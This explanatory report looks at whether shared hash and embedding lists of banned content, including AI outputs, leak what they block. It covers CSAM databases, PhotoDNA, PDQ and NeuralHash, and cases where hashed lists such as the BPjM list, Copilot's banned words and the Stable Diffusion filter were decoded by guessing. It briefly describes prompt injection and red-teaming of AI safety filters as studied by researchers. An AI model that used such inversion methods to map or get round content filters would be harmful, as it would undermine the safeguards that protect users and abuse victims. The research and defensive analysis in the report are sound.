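# Can shared fingerprints of banned AI outputs leak the content they are meant to block?

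## What shared fingerprints are and who shares them

In content moderation, a fingerprint is a short piece of data computed from a picture, video or text that lets a computer recognise the same item again. Online platforms keep lists of fingerprints of banned material, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and terrorist propaganda, and share these lists with one another. A company that receives a list computes fingerprints of its users' uploads, compares them with the list, and reviews or removes any matches. AI developers have started to use the same lists, mainly to clean their training data, and the organisations that keep the lists now also have to deal with AI-generated images.

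The lists hold fingerprints because the content itself is not safe to share. For CSAM, the obstacle is partly legal. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, describes who may hold what, mostly from a US perspective. Police and reporting hotlines may hold both the material and its hashes (the most common kind of fingerprint). AI developers may hold the hashes but, outside narrow exceptions, not the material. The general public may hold neither. For other banned content, the obstacles are different. A collection of working weapon instructions would be dangerous in anyone's hands, and a collection of users' chatbot prompts may contain private information.

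This all depends on a fingerprint revealing much less than the content does, and people who work with fingerprints disagree about whether that is true. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that runs a shared database, tells the public that nobody can reverse-engineer a hash to recreate the original. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) recommends treating hashes that are sent unprotected with almost as much care as the pictures themselves. They disagree partly because "hash" refers to two very different things.

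### Three kinds of fingerprint

An exact hash is a short string that a cryptographic function such as MD5 or SHA-256 computes from a file of any size. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different one. Kale and colleagues describe how some sites that host downloadable AI models keep hashes of model files known to have been tuned to produce CSAM, and block attempts to upload those files. This method reliably catches exact copies but misses a model that someone has altered slightly.

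A perceptual hash is computed from what a picture looks like. If someone shrinks a banned photograph and reposts it, its exact hash will no longer match, but its perceptual hash will differ from the original's in only a few bits. The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance between the two hashes, and each company chooses a match threshold, the largest distance at which it still treats two pictures as the same. The UK regulator Ofcom warns in *Perceptual hashing technology* that the comparison is between images, not the things shown in them. Similar-looking pictures of different objects can therefore match, while quite different photographs of the same object will not.

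Perceptual hashing is routinely used in the field. The Tech Coalition, an association of 60 technology companies that work against online child sexual exploitation, surveys its members each year. According to its *Annual transparency report 2025*, 37 of the 57 members that answered for 2025 used Microsoft's PhotoDNA and 13 used PDQ, a hash that Meta published openly. GIFCT's *Insight* describes a rough equivalent for text, which gives similar hashes to documents with similar wording. The forum applies it to propaganda in PDF form, though at the time of writing it had only about 200 such documents, compared with some 280,000 images.

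An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called the encoder, computes from content so that items with similar meaning get similar numbers. This helps match attacks when two people send a chatbot the same one in different words. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) tested this at Microsoft with prompt injections, which are texts written to make a language model disregard its instructions. Another model rewrote each attack, and the researchers checked whether the fingerprints of the two versions still matched. Their fingerprint, built from an embedding, scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses. SimHash, an older hash for text, scored 0.77. Both methods were nearly perfect when the rewriting changed only a few words, so the embedding had a clear advantage only on full paraphrases.

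A fingerprint that recognises a shrunken photograph has to carry some information about the picture's appearance, and one that recognises a paraphrase has to carry some of the meaning. Gill and colleagues say that plain embeddings are unsafe to share because other researchers have rebuilt text from them. Their design strips personal details from the prompt, then coarsens the embedding and adds noise to it before anything leaves the service. This risk matters for AI outputs because a language model seldom words an answer the same way twice, so a list of exact hashes of banned answers would catch very little. A list that worked well for text would probably have to use embeddings, the kind of fingerprint that carries most of the content.

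### From a flagged item to a match at another company

Suppose a moderator at one company finds an abuse image that nobody has recorded before. According to its *Transparency Report*, Google may hash such an item for its internal repository, and it also contributes hashes to a database at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse to which American companies must report CSAM they become aware of. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list shared with companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A second company computes the same type of hash for each upload and compares it with those on the list. If a hash is identical or within the company's threshold, the company removes the item and reports it.

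The procedure varies by programme. GIFCT's members query a central database. In Lantern, the Tech Coalition's own sharing programme, members review material by hand before uploading a signal. Recipients may act only after doing their own review and finding a breach of their own rules. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, no shared entry triggers an automatic penalty.

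The sender and receiver of a fingerprint must compute it in the same way. Incompatible video hashes caused enough trouble that NCMEC, Meta, Google, Thorn and the Tech Coalition set up a project to bridge them, which re-hashed 435,000 videos in 2025. Gill and colleagues also require every participating service to use the same method. A participant that does the matching on its own systems can therefore fingerprint any material, including material no user ever uploaded, and check whether the result is on the list. The scheme could not work without this ability, which is also what a guessing attack needs.

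Matching also finds only what somebody has already flagged. The Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026) makes this point and says that companies add classifiers (models trained to recognise a category of content) and behavioural signals to look for new material. An image generator makes a new picture each time it runs, so a shared list can stop a known AI-generated image from circulating further but does little about new ones.

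### Who shares what today

NCMEC runs the largest of the lists considered here. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that assesses reports of abuse imagery, keeps another. Its staff assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025 and added 317,101 of them to the list as new, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. GIFCT keeps a database for terrorist and violent extremist material, and the latest available count is in its *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025). Lantern differs from these because its members exchange web addresses, account details and keywords as well as hashes.

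| List | Fingerprints | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | more than 12.1 million hashes, end of 2025 | 78 companies |
| IWF | 3,224,085 hashes, end of 2025 | 54 subscribing members |
| GIFCT | 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, 2024 | member companies |
| Lantern (Tech Coalition) | 369,230 hashes among 983,602 signals shared in 2025 | 31 enrolled companies |

The rows do not add up to a total because the same picture may be on several lists and many companies match against more than one. In 2025, 22 Tech Coalition members used the IWF's list and 18 used one kept by Thorn.

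NCMEC also runs a smaller service, Take It Down, for people who fear that a sexual image of them, taken before they turned 18, may be online. They can have the image hashed, and NCMEC passes the hash to participating platforms. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos. These entries differ in that some of the images may never have circulated, so if somebody could rebuild one from its hash, the list would expose the person it was meant to protect.

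A fair amount of this sharing involves AI developers as recipients. Kale and colleagues report that developers can get hashes through bodies such as NCMEC and check training data against them. Amazon's AI services alone sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 about possible CSAM in training datasets, although these contained no actionable information about offenders or victims. OpenAI has a seat on the Tech Coalition's board, and Stability AI and NVIDIA joined the association in 2025. Anthropic joined GIFCT the same year, along with TikTok, Roblox, GitHub and three others, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). GIFCT's announcement gives no details about what Anthropic contributes to the database or checks against it.

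Evidence that anyone shares fingerprints of AI *outputs* is much thinner. NCMEC has classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM since 2023, but its report does not give the number that are on the hash list. The Tech Coalition's press release, *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026), reports 5,000 AI-related signals in Lantern in 2025, a 17-fold increase, but the full report shows that none was a hash of a generated image and none came from an AI developer. All 5,641 signals, up from 327 the year before, were web addresses from social media companies. The most common type was a link to a "nudify" service, which uses AI to undress people in photographs.

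Lantern's members also shared 32,729 entries in a category that combines keywords with prompts for generative AI. The Tech Coalition does not report separate counts for the two. It plans a working group in 2026 for participants that offer AI services, to settle how such companies should share and use signals.

### What AI laboratories share with one another

The closest thing to a channel between the leading laboratories is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. In March 2025 all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks particular to the most capable AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* names three categories:

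- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, with jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning as examples;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, including information on who is behind such attempts;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks.

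The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is deliberately limited to national security and public safety. The Forum's descriptions of it do not mention CSAM or terrorist propaganda, which other bodies handle. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and limits recipients to using the shared information for a set of safety purposes, including improving detection systems, testing models and strengthening safeguards.

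Only some of what members share through the channel is public. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*, part of an outside review of AI companies, called the details of implementation and use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 gives more detail. It reports that members have exchanged information on security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols, and that the Forum intends to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. A jailbreak repository sounds more like a collection of the prompts themselves than a list of fingerprints, but the Forum has not said what form the entries take.

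A search of the open web, research papers and news found no case of competing laboratories sharing a database of hashes or embeddings of flagged AI outputs. This is weak evidence that no such database exists, because the Forum's exchange is confidential and its terms seem to allow one, since they cover jailbreak material and permit use for detection. Still, the Forum has published three statements about the agreement in a little over a year, and none mentions a fingerprint list.

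Several proposals come close to this idea. *BinaryShield* is designed for separate AI services within one company that privacy rules prevent from sharing users' prompts with each other. Gill and colleagues evaluated it on datasets and report no deployment between rival firms. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls on the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where frontier developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. This goes further than the US government's AI Action Plan, whose version of the centre serves industries that use AI but leaves out the companies that build it. More than 100 technology companies and other organisations have proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange for security incidents involving AI agents (Cybersecurity Dive, August 2026). The centre proposed in *AI Integrity* and this exchange would both circulate reports about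 attacks and failures, rather than a list that a computer checks outputs against. Kale and colleagues want AI providers to join data-sharing programmes so that more companies can see adversarial prompts, and they ask researchers for a way to hash models that still works after small modifications.

AI developers already use fingerprint lists that hotlines and platforms built for photographs and videos. Six of them also exchange security information under an agreement whose technical form is undisclosed. As far as is publicly known, a fingerprint list of banned AI outputs shared between laboratories is still only a proposal. Most of the evidence on what such a list would leak therefore comes from two related cases, the image hashes that platforms use now and the embeddings that companies store for search.

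### What can leak, and to whom

"Leak" can mean three things here. *Reconstruction*, which researchers also call inversion, means recovering the content, or a recognisable approximation of it, from the fingerprint alone. This is the worst outcome for a victim of abuse, because their picture would exist again somewhere the list was supposed to keep it out of.

*Confirmation* is a smaller leak but usually easier to exploit. An attacker who already has an item, or can guess it, learns only that it is on the list of flagged items. A person who trades in abuse images could learn which of his files the platforms recognise. Someone who attacks AI models could learn which of his prompts a laboratory has caught, and stop using them.

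In *attribute leakage*, an attacker learns something about an item without seeing it, such as its type of content, the subject of a text, or perhaps whether a particular person appears in a picture. Some of this information can be learned without an attack, because the lists include it openly for their users, and even a perfect hash would not hide it. The IWF labels its hashes with a severity grade and, except for some older entries, the type of sexual activity shown. GIFCT's labels can name the terrorist organisation concerned. Alongside the protected fingerprint, the *BinaryShield* design shares, in readable form, the region where an attack occurred and the software tools involved, because Gill and colleagues class these details as non-private.

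How serious each leak is depends on who has the fingerprints. An outsider who steals a copy of a list can analyse it indefinitely, because no one can take the copy back. Whether he can also compute his own fingerprints depends on the method. PDQ's code is public, whereas companies obtain PhotoDNA under licence. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* considers both this kind of intruder and a dishonest service provider that received the fingerprints legitimately.

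That provider is a member of the scheme, and members are harder to guard against than thieves because the scheme is meant to give them access. NCMEC shares its list with 78 companies, and a single dishonest employee at any of them might be able to misuse it. Lantern's managers try to reduce the risk with an application process, a legal agreement and yearly compliance reviews. These measures affect who joins and how members behave, but they don't change the information in the fingerprints.

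The operator of the database can see every entry and usually who contributed it. If members send in queries, the operator may also see what they are looking for. Lantern splits this role between the Tech Coalition, which grants access, and Meta, which provides the platform that holds the data. Reconstruction of images by the operator is hardly a worry for NCMEC and the IWF, because these hotlines lawfully hold the originals. But the operator of a list shared among AI laboratories might have no right to see the prompts and outputs behind the entries. The list's members would also be competitors, each with reasons to keep the others from learning what its users ask and where its models fail.

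## Guessing the entries on a hashed list

A cryptographic hash function works in one direction only. An MD5 hash is 128 bits long, even for a two-hour film, so most of the film's information is lost and an unlimited number of other files would give the same hash. Nobody has found a practical way to work back from an MD5 hash to any file that produces it, let alone to the original file.

Hashing doesn't protect the entries on a list from someone who has a good idea of what they might be. The hash function is public, so an attacker who holds the list can hash every candidate he can think of and look for the results on it. This is a guessing attack, also called a dictionary attack because people trying to recover passwords used to run through the words in a dictionary. It doesn't require breaking the hash function, because the attacker runs it forwards, as a platform does when it checks an upload.

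The difficulty of guessing the entries therefore depends on the number of plausible candidates. A few hundred million domain names are registered worldwide. A computer that calculates a million hashes a second, a modest speed for MD5, can hash 400 million names in under seven minutes.

Photographs, at the other extreme, have too many possible forms to guess. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible levels of brightness for each pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms. Most of these would look like static, but there are still too many realistic photographs to try, even for someone who knows the subject in detail. A guesser who had narrowed every pixel to two neighbouring levels would still have 2^10,000 candidates, or about 10^3,010, far more than any computer could try. Only someone who already has the exact file can match it to an entry, and that takes a single guess.

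### The German list of blocked websites

The best-known case of a decoded blocklist comes from Germany. The BPjM, then the agency responsible for media harmful to young people, kept an index of such media. The parts covering films, games, books and recordings were public and available in any major library, but the parts covering websites were secret. Search engines and router manufacturers needed the web addresses to filter them, so the agency sent them out as MD5 hashes. A router with the filter switched on hashed the address of each site a user tried to open and blocked the site if the hash was on the list.

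In 2014 an anonymous hacker logged in to one of these routers and copied the file, according to the technology magazine Motherboard. In *Interview with BPjM-Leaker*, later published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, the hacker described the rest of the work as a puzzle. The hacker first tried a few sites that seemed certain to be on such a list, until a match showed how the agency prepared an address before hashing it. Extracting the file and finding this match took two evenings. The hacker then gathered large collections of domain names, hashed them and compared the results with the list. The collecting took few hours in total, spread over several months, and the hacker thought first-year computer science homework was usually harder.

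The result was a readable list of roughly 3,000 addresses. This may have been a high share of the hashes, but the leaker did not give the share in the interview, and the press counts are too imprecise to calculate it. Motherboard's article mentions nearly 3,000 addresses in one place and around 3,700 sites in another.

The decoded entries also showed that the agency had maintained the list badly. Techdirt's *German Government Tries To Censor Publication Of Its List Of Censored Websites* (2014) quotes the leaker's finding that only 50 to 60 per cent of the listed domains still offered the objectionable content. About a tenth were no longer registered. Some entries contained typing errors, so they could never match the page the agency wanted to block, and one entry covered all the sales listings on Discogs, a large music database. The leaker recovered some of the mistyped entries too, so a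 typing error did not always hide an entry.

The official reaction came mainly from the KJM, Germany's commission for the protection of minors in the media. It threatened netzpolitik.org with a criminal complaint for linking to the list, and the site removed the link. The KJM also wrote to Neocities, the American host of the leaker's page, saying that the list included addresses of child sexual abuse material and asking it to take the page offline. As netzpolitik.org reported in *BPjM-Leak*, the host and the leaker agreed to remove the addresses temporarily, but the description of the weakness stayed up. By then other sites had copied the list.

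It is hard to tell how much harm the publication did. The leaker knew of no domain on the list with child abuse material, but had stopped checking after a small part of the 3,000 sites. If the KJM was right, the decoded list was a directory of such material. Kyle Drake, the founder of Neocities, told Motherboard that German courts had refused lawyers access to the list for this reason. He also thought the secrecy left wrongly listed sites with no way to object, and the Discogs entry supports that complaint to some extent.

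The leak had little to do with the weakness of MD5, though Drake partly blamed it and was right that MD5 had been broken for years. The known break lets an attacker construct two different files with the same hash. This matters for digital signatures and can cause trouble on a blocklist, but it doesn't help anyone recover addresses from a hashed list. If the agency had used SHA-256, testing the same collection of domain names would have given the same result, a little more slowly.

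The agency's successor, the BzKJ, still keeps a non-public part of the index. According to BzKJ (2026), its review board added a page of a free AI image generator to that part in December 2025 because of sexual depictions of minors. *BPJM*, an entry in the hobbyist router wiki BoxMatrix, uses the agency's new name and describes the website list as MD5 hashes of addresses and domains. This suggests that the format stayed in use after the leak, although the entry could easily be out of date.

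### The words GitHub Copilot would not read or write

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant that suggests code as a developer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that the software came with a list of 1,170 hashed words. Copilot did not respond if the user's text contained one of these words, and it withheld any suggestion that contained one.

Dolan-Gavitt decoded entries by guessing. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", along with slurs and other offensive terms. He called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment. Ordinary users had run into the filter without knowing what was on the list. In a GitHub forum thread, *Copilot stops working on gender*, they complained that the assistant stopped making suggestions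 when their code contained words such as "gender" or "sex".

NYU's account gives no count of the words he recovered, and a count alone would hide a difficulty that the German leaker did not have. *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2021) documents that Copilot's list used a simple hash only 32 bits long. A hash of this length has about 4.3 billion possible values. There are far more possible strings, so many different strings must share each value. Cryptographers call two inputs with the same hash a collision.

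The number of false matches depends on how widely the attacker searches. Dolan-Gavitt, under the user name moyix, also published a program that searches all strings of eleven lower-case letters for those with a given hash. There are 26^11 eleven-letter strings, or about 3.7 quadrillion, and 4.3 billion possible hash values, so each value matches about 850,000 strings on average. This search would certainly find any eleven-letter entry, but the attacker would have to pick it out from hundreds of thousands of other matches, nearly all of them gibberish.

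A search through real words gives much firmer results. If a hash spreads its inputs evenly, the expected number of accidental matches is

candidates tried × entries on the list ÷ possible hash values.

For a dictionary of 100,000 words and Copilot's 1,170 entries, the expected number of false matches is about 0.03, so the attacker would most likely see none. With ten million candidates, which might include misspellings and compound words, he should expect about three. With a billion, he should expect more than 270, and he would have to use plausibility to judge which matches GitHub had intended. The familiar words in NYU's account are therefore probably right, but an odd spelling found only in a very wide search would deserve some doubt.

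Trying a word in Copilot could confirm that Copilot refuses it, but not that anyone chose to ban it. A filter that compares hashes also blocks any innocent string that shares a hash with a banned word.

This uncertainty gave GitHub a small amount of protection, but it came with a risk of blocking harmless text. For the German list, the same calculation gives practically zero accidental matches because MD5 has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a match was as good as proof that a guess was correct.

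Guessing has also worked on embeddings of short phrases. The safety filter released in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion stored 17 banned concepts as embeddings. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, identified 15 of them exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. They later learned of a public list of the concepts in plain words, which confirmed their guesses.

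### What salts and secret keys change

Websites have faced guessing attacks on stored passwords for decades. Their standard defence is a salt, a random value that the site adds to each password before hashing it and stores next to the hash. Two users with the same password get different hashes. An attacker who steals the file can't look the hashes up in a table prepared in advance and has to repeat every guess for every user.

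Salting suits passwords because the site knows who is logging in, so it can look up that user's salt and compute one hash. A platform checking an upload doesn't know which entry, if any, the upload might match. If each entry had its own salt, the platform would have to hash the upload once for every entry. With a list the size of NCMEC's, this would mean more than 12 million calculations per file, instead of the one needed today.

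The attacker's extra work would be manageable, though, when the list is short. If each of the 3,000 German entries had its own salt, trying 400 million domains would have taken 1.2 trillion hashes. The modest computer described above would need about two weeks to compute them, and a graphics card that computes billions of MD5 hashes a second would need minutes. If Copilot's list were salted the same way, the modest computer could try a dictionary of 100,000 words against it in about two minutes.

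A single salt for the whole list would avoid the burden on the platform but give much less protection. Although it would make tables prepared in advance useless, anyone who had the list would also have the salt and could guess as fast as before.

Another method from password storage is to make the hash function deliberately slow. If each hash took a tenth of a second, hashing 400 million domains would take a single processor more than a year, although someone who rented a thousand processors would finish in about half a day. The dictionary of 100,000 words would still take one processor less than three hours. Meanwhile, a platform with a billion uploads a day would need more than 1,100 processors running constantly, because an honest user of the list has to hash every upload, while an attacker has to hash each guess only once. A slow hash also does little against someone whose first few thousand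 guesses are good. Openwall's *Password Cracking* (2024), a conference talk about guessing hashed passwords, counts the work of generating candidates separately from hashing them and treats the order of the search as a problem of its own.

A secret key gives more protection. A keyed hash function takes a key as well as the content, and without the key nobody can compute the correct hash of anything. A thief who stole only the list could not test any guess, even one as obvious as "sex". If the key is long and random, he can't guess that either. This is very strong protection against outsiders, and it requires almost nothing extra from the platform.

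But every company that checks uploads on its own systems needs the key, and with it the company can still hash any candidate and compare the result with the list. An intruder who steals both the key and the list can do the same. A shared key therefore protects only against outsiders, and only while every member keeps it safe. Replacing the key after a theft would protect new versions of the list, but the thief could keep guessing the entries in the stolen copy.

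The German and American lists both reached outsiders inside products they could examine. The BPjM's hashes were in home routers, and Copilot's came with software on developers' own computers. For the filters to work, a key would have had to be in the same places. Having to find it might have delayed the leaker and Dolan-Gavitt, but both were already examining a product that contained everything needed for a match.

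The operator could also give each member a separate key and a separately hashed copy of the list. A key stolen from one company would then be useless against another company's copy. But each company could still guess at the entries in its own copy, and since all the copies contain the same entries, one successful insider would be enough to expose them. To stop insiders from guessing freely, the key has to stay with one party that answers members' queries and can limit how many they make. Several cryptographic protocols allow that party to answer queries without seeing them.

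### Which banned AI outputs someone could guess

An attacker could recover the short entries from a list of exact hashes shared among AI developers. Single words are the clearest case, since most are in a dictionary. Names of people, organisations and substances are in directories and catalogues that anyone can download. A ten-digit telephone number, which a developer might want to block because a model had revealed it, has at most ten billion possible values, and a modest computer could try them all in under three hours. Stock phrases and slogans are somewhat harder to guess because words combine in so many ways, but people repeat them, so an attacker can collect them much as the German leaker collected domain names.

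An attacker can't feasibly guess a long text that a model has newly written. Even if he could narrow every word of a 100-word answer down to two options, he would have 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take around 40 billion years. A unique generated image is even harder to guess, for the same reason as a photograph. But if a model has reproduced a published manifesto word for word, anyone with the manifesto can hash it and find it on the list, however long it is.

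Exact hashes therefore conceal AI outputs least well where they would be most useful for blocking them. A banned name or slogan recurs in exactly the same form, which allows its hash to catch it but also allows an attacker to guess it. A long answer is hard to recover from its hash, but the hash will seldom match anything the model writes later.

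## How perceptual hashes describe a picture

Police often come across altered copies of pictures they already know, and exact hashes miss these copies. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) explain in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a test by the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, that abuse images often pick up watermarks, added text and new file formats as they circulate. Investigators then have to look at the same picture again. Perceptual hashes are meant to spare them this repeat viewing. The simplest perceptual hash is easy to work out by hand.

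### An average hash, worked in full

An average hash records which parts of a picture are brighter than the picture's average. The software converts the picture to grey, shrinks it to a small grid and compares each square with the grid's mean brightness. It writes 1 for a square brighter than the mean and 0 for any other. According to Ofcom, the usual grid is 8 by 8, which gives 64 bits, but a 4 by 4 grid is enough to show the method.

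Suppose a photograph of a person in dark clothes against a bright sky shrinks to the 16 values in the table's second column, where 0 is black and 255 is white. They add up to 2,000, so the mean is 125. All four squares in the top row are brighter than the mean, so that row becomes 1111. The whole hash, read row by row, is 1111 1001 0000 0001.

Someone then pastes a white logo into the bottom left corner. That square rises from 90 to 250, and the mean rises to 135.

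| Row | Original | Bits | With logo | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 210, 190, 180 | 1111 | 200, 210, 190, 180 | 1111 |
| 2 | 190, 60, 70, 170 | 1001 | 190, 60, 70, 170 | 1001 |
| 3 | 120, 50, 40, 110 | 0000 | 120, 50, 40, 110 | 0000 |
| 4 | 90, 80, 110, 130 | 0001 | 250, 80, 110, 130 | 1000 |

Two bits differ, so the Hamming distance is 2. One belongs to the square with the logo. The other belongs to the bottom right square, which has not changed, and it flipped because the mean rose from just below that square's value to just above it. Brightening the whole picture by 20 would have changed no bits, because the mean would have risen by the same amount as every square.

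If the bits of unrelated pictures were like coin tosses, two such pictures would differ in about 8 of the 16. A match threshold of 3 would catch the copy with the logo, but about 1% of unrelated pictures would also match by chance, so real systems need longer hashes.

Similar pictures can have similar perceptual hashes, but their exact hashes look unrelated. In a talk on their paper *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues show two similar pictures whose perceptual hashes begin 0b07008009 and 0c07008409. The pictures' SHA hashes, which are exact hashes, begin 57ead5f6f8 and 97d071d6e6.

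The 16 bits in the example also form a crude picture. Anyone who paints the ones white and the zeros black will see a bright band across the top that reaches a little way down both sides, with a dark mass below. They couldn't tell that the dark mass is a person, but they would know roughly where it is.

### PhotoDNA

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, and companies that want it have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Researchers have pieced together how it works from partial descriptions and a leaked copy of the software.

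According to Steinebach's reconstruction in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024), the software converts the picture to grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels. It then divides this thumbnail into 36 squares, six across and six down. Each square is 6 pixels wide and overlaps its neighbours by 2 pixels, so that trimming the picture slightly does not change the hash much.

Within each square, the software measures edges, which are places where brightness changes from one pixel to the next. It adds up the changes separately for four directions, depending on whether the picture gets lighter towards the right, left, top or bottom. Each total becomes a number from 0 to 255, and 255 apparently also stands for anything higher. Each number takes one byte, so four numbers for each of 36 squares take 144 bytes.

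The hash therefore keeps the rough position and strength of the edges, and which side of each edge is lighter. When Steinebach swapped light and dark in a simple test shape, the high values moved from one direction to another. The hash loses detail much finer than a twenty-sixth of the picture's width. It also loses colour. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) found in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* that the hash depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values.

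Researchers mostly compare two PhotoDNA hashes by Euclidean distance. They subtract each number in one hash from the matching number in the other, square the 144 differences, add them up and take the square root. Counting differing bits would not be sensible, since the hashes consist of numbers from 0 to 255.

Steinebach knows of no official match threshold. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that earlier research recommended a value between 150 and 175. Two hashes would have a distance of 150 if each of their 144 numbers differed by 12.5.

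Steinebach tested what such a threshold tolerates by scaling 2,000 photographs to 400 pixels on the longer side and then editing them. At a threshold of 100, about 90% of lightly compressed copies matched their originals. Cropped copies needed higher thresholds. He needed between 125 and 150 to recognise copies that had lost one row and one column of pixels, and 225 to 250 for nine rows and columns, which is well above the recommended range.

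### PDQ

Facebook, now Meta, released PDQ in 2019. In its announcement, *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the company says that PDQ draws heavily on pHash, an older public hash, although its engineers built PDQ separately. NCMEC's Take It Down service uses PDQ.

According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, a version of PDQ written in the Go programming language first shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, converts it to grey, smooths it and reduces it to 64 by 64. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a mixture of 4,096 wave patterns. The slowest patterns change gently from one side of the picture to the other, and the fastest alternate between light and dark from pixel to pixel. The transform gives each pattern a number that measures how much of it the picture contains.

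PDQ keeps the numbers for 256 of the slow patterns and discards the rest, which describe fine texture and sharp outlines. It then compares each of the 256 numbers with their median and writes 1 if the number is larger and 0 otherwise. Each pattern extends over the whole picture, so a bit in a PDQ hash, unlike a bit in an average hash, doesn't correspond to one spot. Together, the bits still describe the broad layout of light and dark.

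The median normally splits the numbers in half, so a PDQ hash has 128 ones and 128 zeros, and the distance between two such hashes is always even. Dalins and colleagues give 30 as the recommended match threshold, while the Go documentation gives 31. For ordinary pictures the two thresholds are equivalent, because the distance can't be exactly 31. Unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 bits.

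Few researchers can test on child exploitation material, but Dalins and colleagues had access to 225,887 images that police had classed as such across ten investigations. They changed the file format of each image and found that nearly 95% of the hashes stayed identical and 99.96% stayed within the threshold. Almost all thumbnails 256 pixels long matched, as did most copies with a line of text added.

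Their heavier edits disrupted matching more. An opaque police logo in the corner, a quarter as long as the picture's shorter side, pushed just over half the images past the threshold. Cropping away less than 5% of a picture could do the same, and after a crop of about 20% the distances were close to those of unrelated pictures. Cropping shifts a picture's broad layout, even if a person would still recognise the picture at once.

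### NeuralHash

Apple presented NeuralHash in 2021 as part of a plan to check photographs on users' devices before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. It withdrew the plan after criticism from privacy and security experts, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that the hash function is still on Apple's devices.

NeuralHash first runs a picture through a neural network, which Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues extracted from a Mac and describe in *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash*. The network turns a colour picture of 360 by 360 pixels into an embedding of 128 numbers. A second stage turns the embedding into a 96-bit hash.

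The second stage is easier to picture with two numbers than with 128. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. Suppose 96 straight lines run through the centre of the sheet, and one bit for each line records which side the point is on. Two points in nearly the same direction from the centre will be on the same side of almost every line, so their hashes will be almost the same. NeuralHash does this in 128 dimensions, with planes instead of lines. The bits give the point's approximate direction but not its distance from the centre.

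Training, rather than an engineer, determined what each of the 128 numbers stands for. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) describes how Apple trained the network on pairs of pictures. Some pairs were a picture and an edited copy, and others were two pictures that people would not see as the same. Training continued until the network handled both kinds well. The hash therefore keeps whatever helped the network do this, which is much harder to describe than the edges in PhotoDNA or the waves in PDQ.

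Hintersdorf and colleagues edited nearly 1.3 million pictures and measured the share of the hash's 96 bits that changed. Compression and changes in colour saturation had little effect. Shifting a picture by 32 pixels both sideways and vertically changed about 11% of the bits. Mirroring it changed 29%, or about 28 bits, and flipping it vertically changed 37%.

NeuralHash has no commonly cited match distance. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only identical hashes as matches, although they read Apple's documents as allowing near matches too. The threshold of about 30 that Apple's engineers have mentioned was the number of matching pictures an account would need before Apple reviewed it, not a match distance.

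### Why tolerance works against secrecy

In 2008 Microsoft, NCMEC and Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped create PhotoDNA, drew up four requirements for a hash that would detect abuse images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote them. Two of the requirements were that the hash should recognise at least 99% of the images it was meant to detect and that it should not extract or share any identifiable image content.

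Meeting both requirements with a hash alone is hard. An edited copy's hash can stay close to the original's only if it records something the two pictures share, which in practice is mostly the layout of light and dark.

Tolerating edits helps a perceptual hash keep parts of a picture secret, because the hash has to leave out whatever the edits change. It usually omits colour and fine detail, which may include a small tattoo or a line of print. But it has to keep the features that make the picture recognisable after editing, and in an intimate photograph these may include the position and outline of a body.

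Someone trying to guess an unknown picture from its perceptual hash can work in steps, because the distance between the guess's hash and the target hash tends to shrink as the guess gets closer. They can keep the changes that reduce the distance and discard the others, and they don't need the exact picture to learn what it shows. This doesn't work with SHA-256, because a guess that is right except for one pixel looks just as wrong as a random one.

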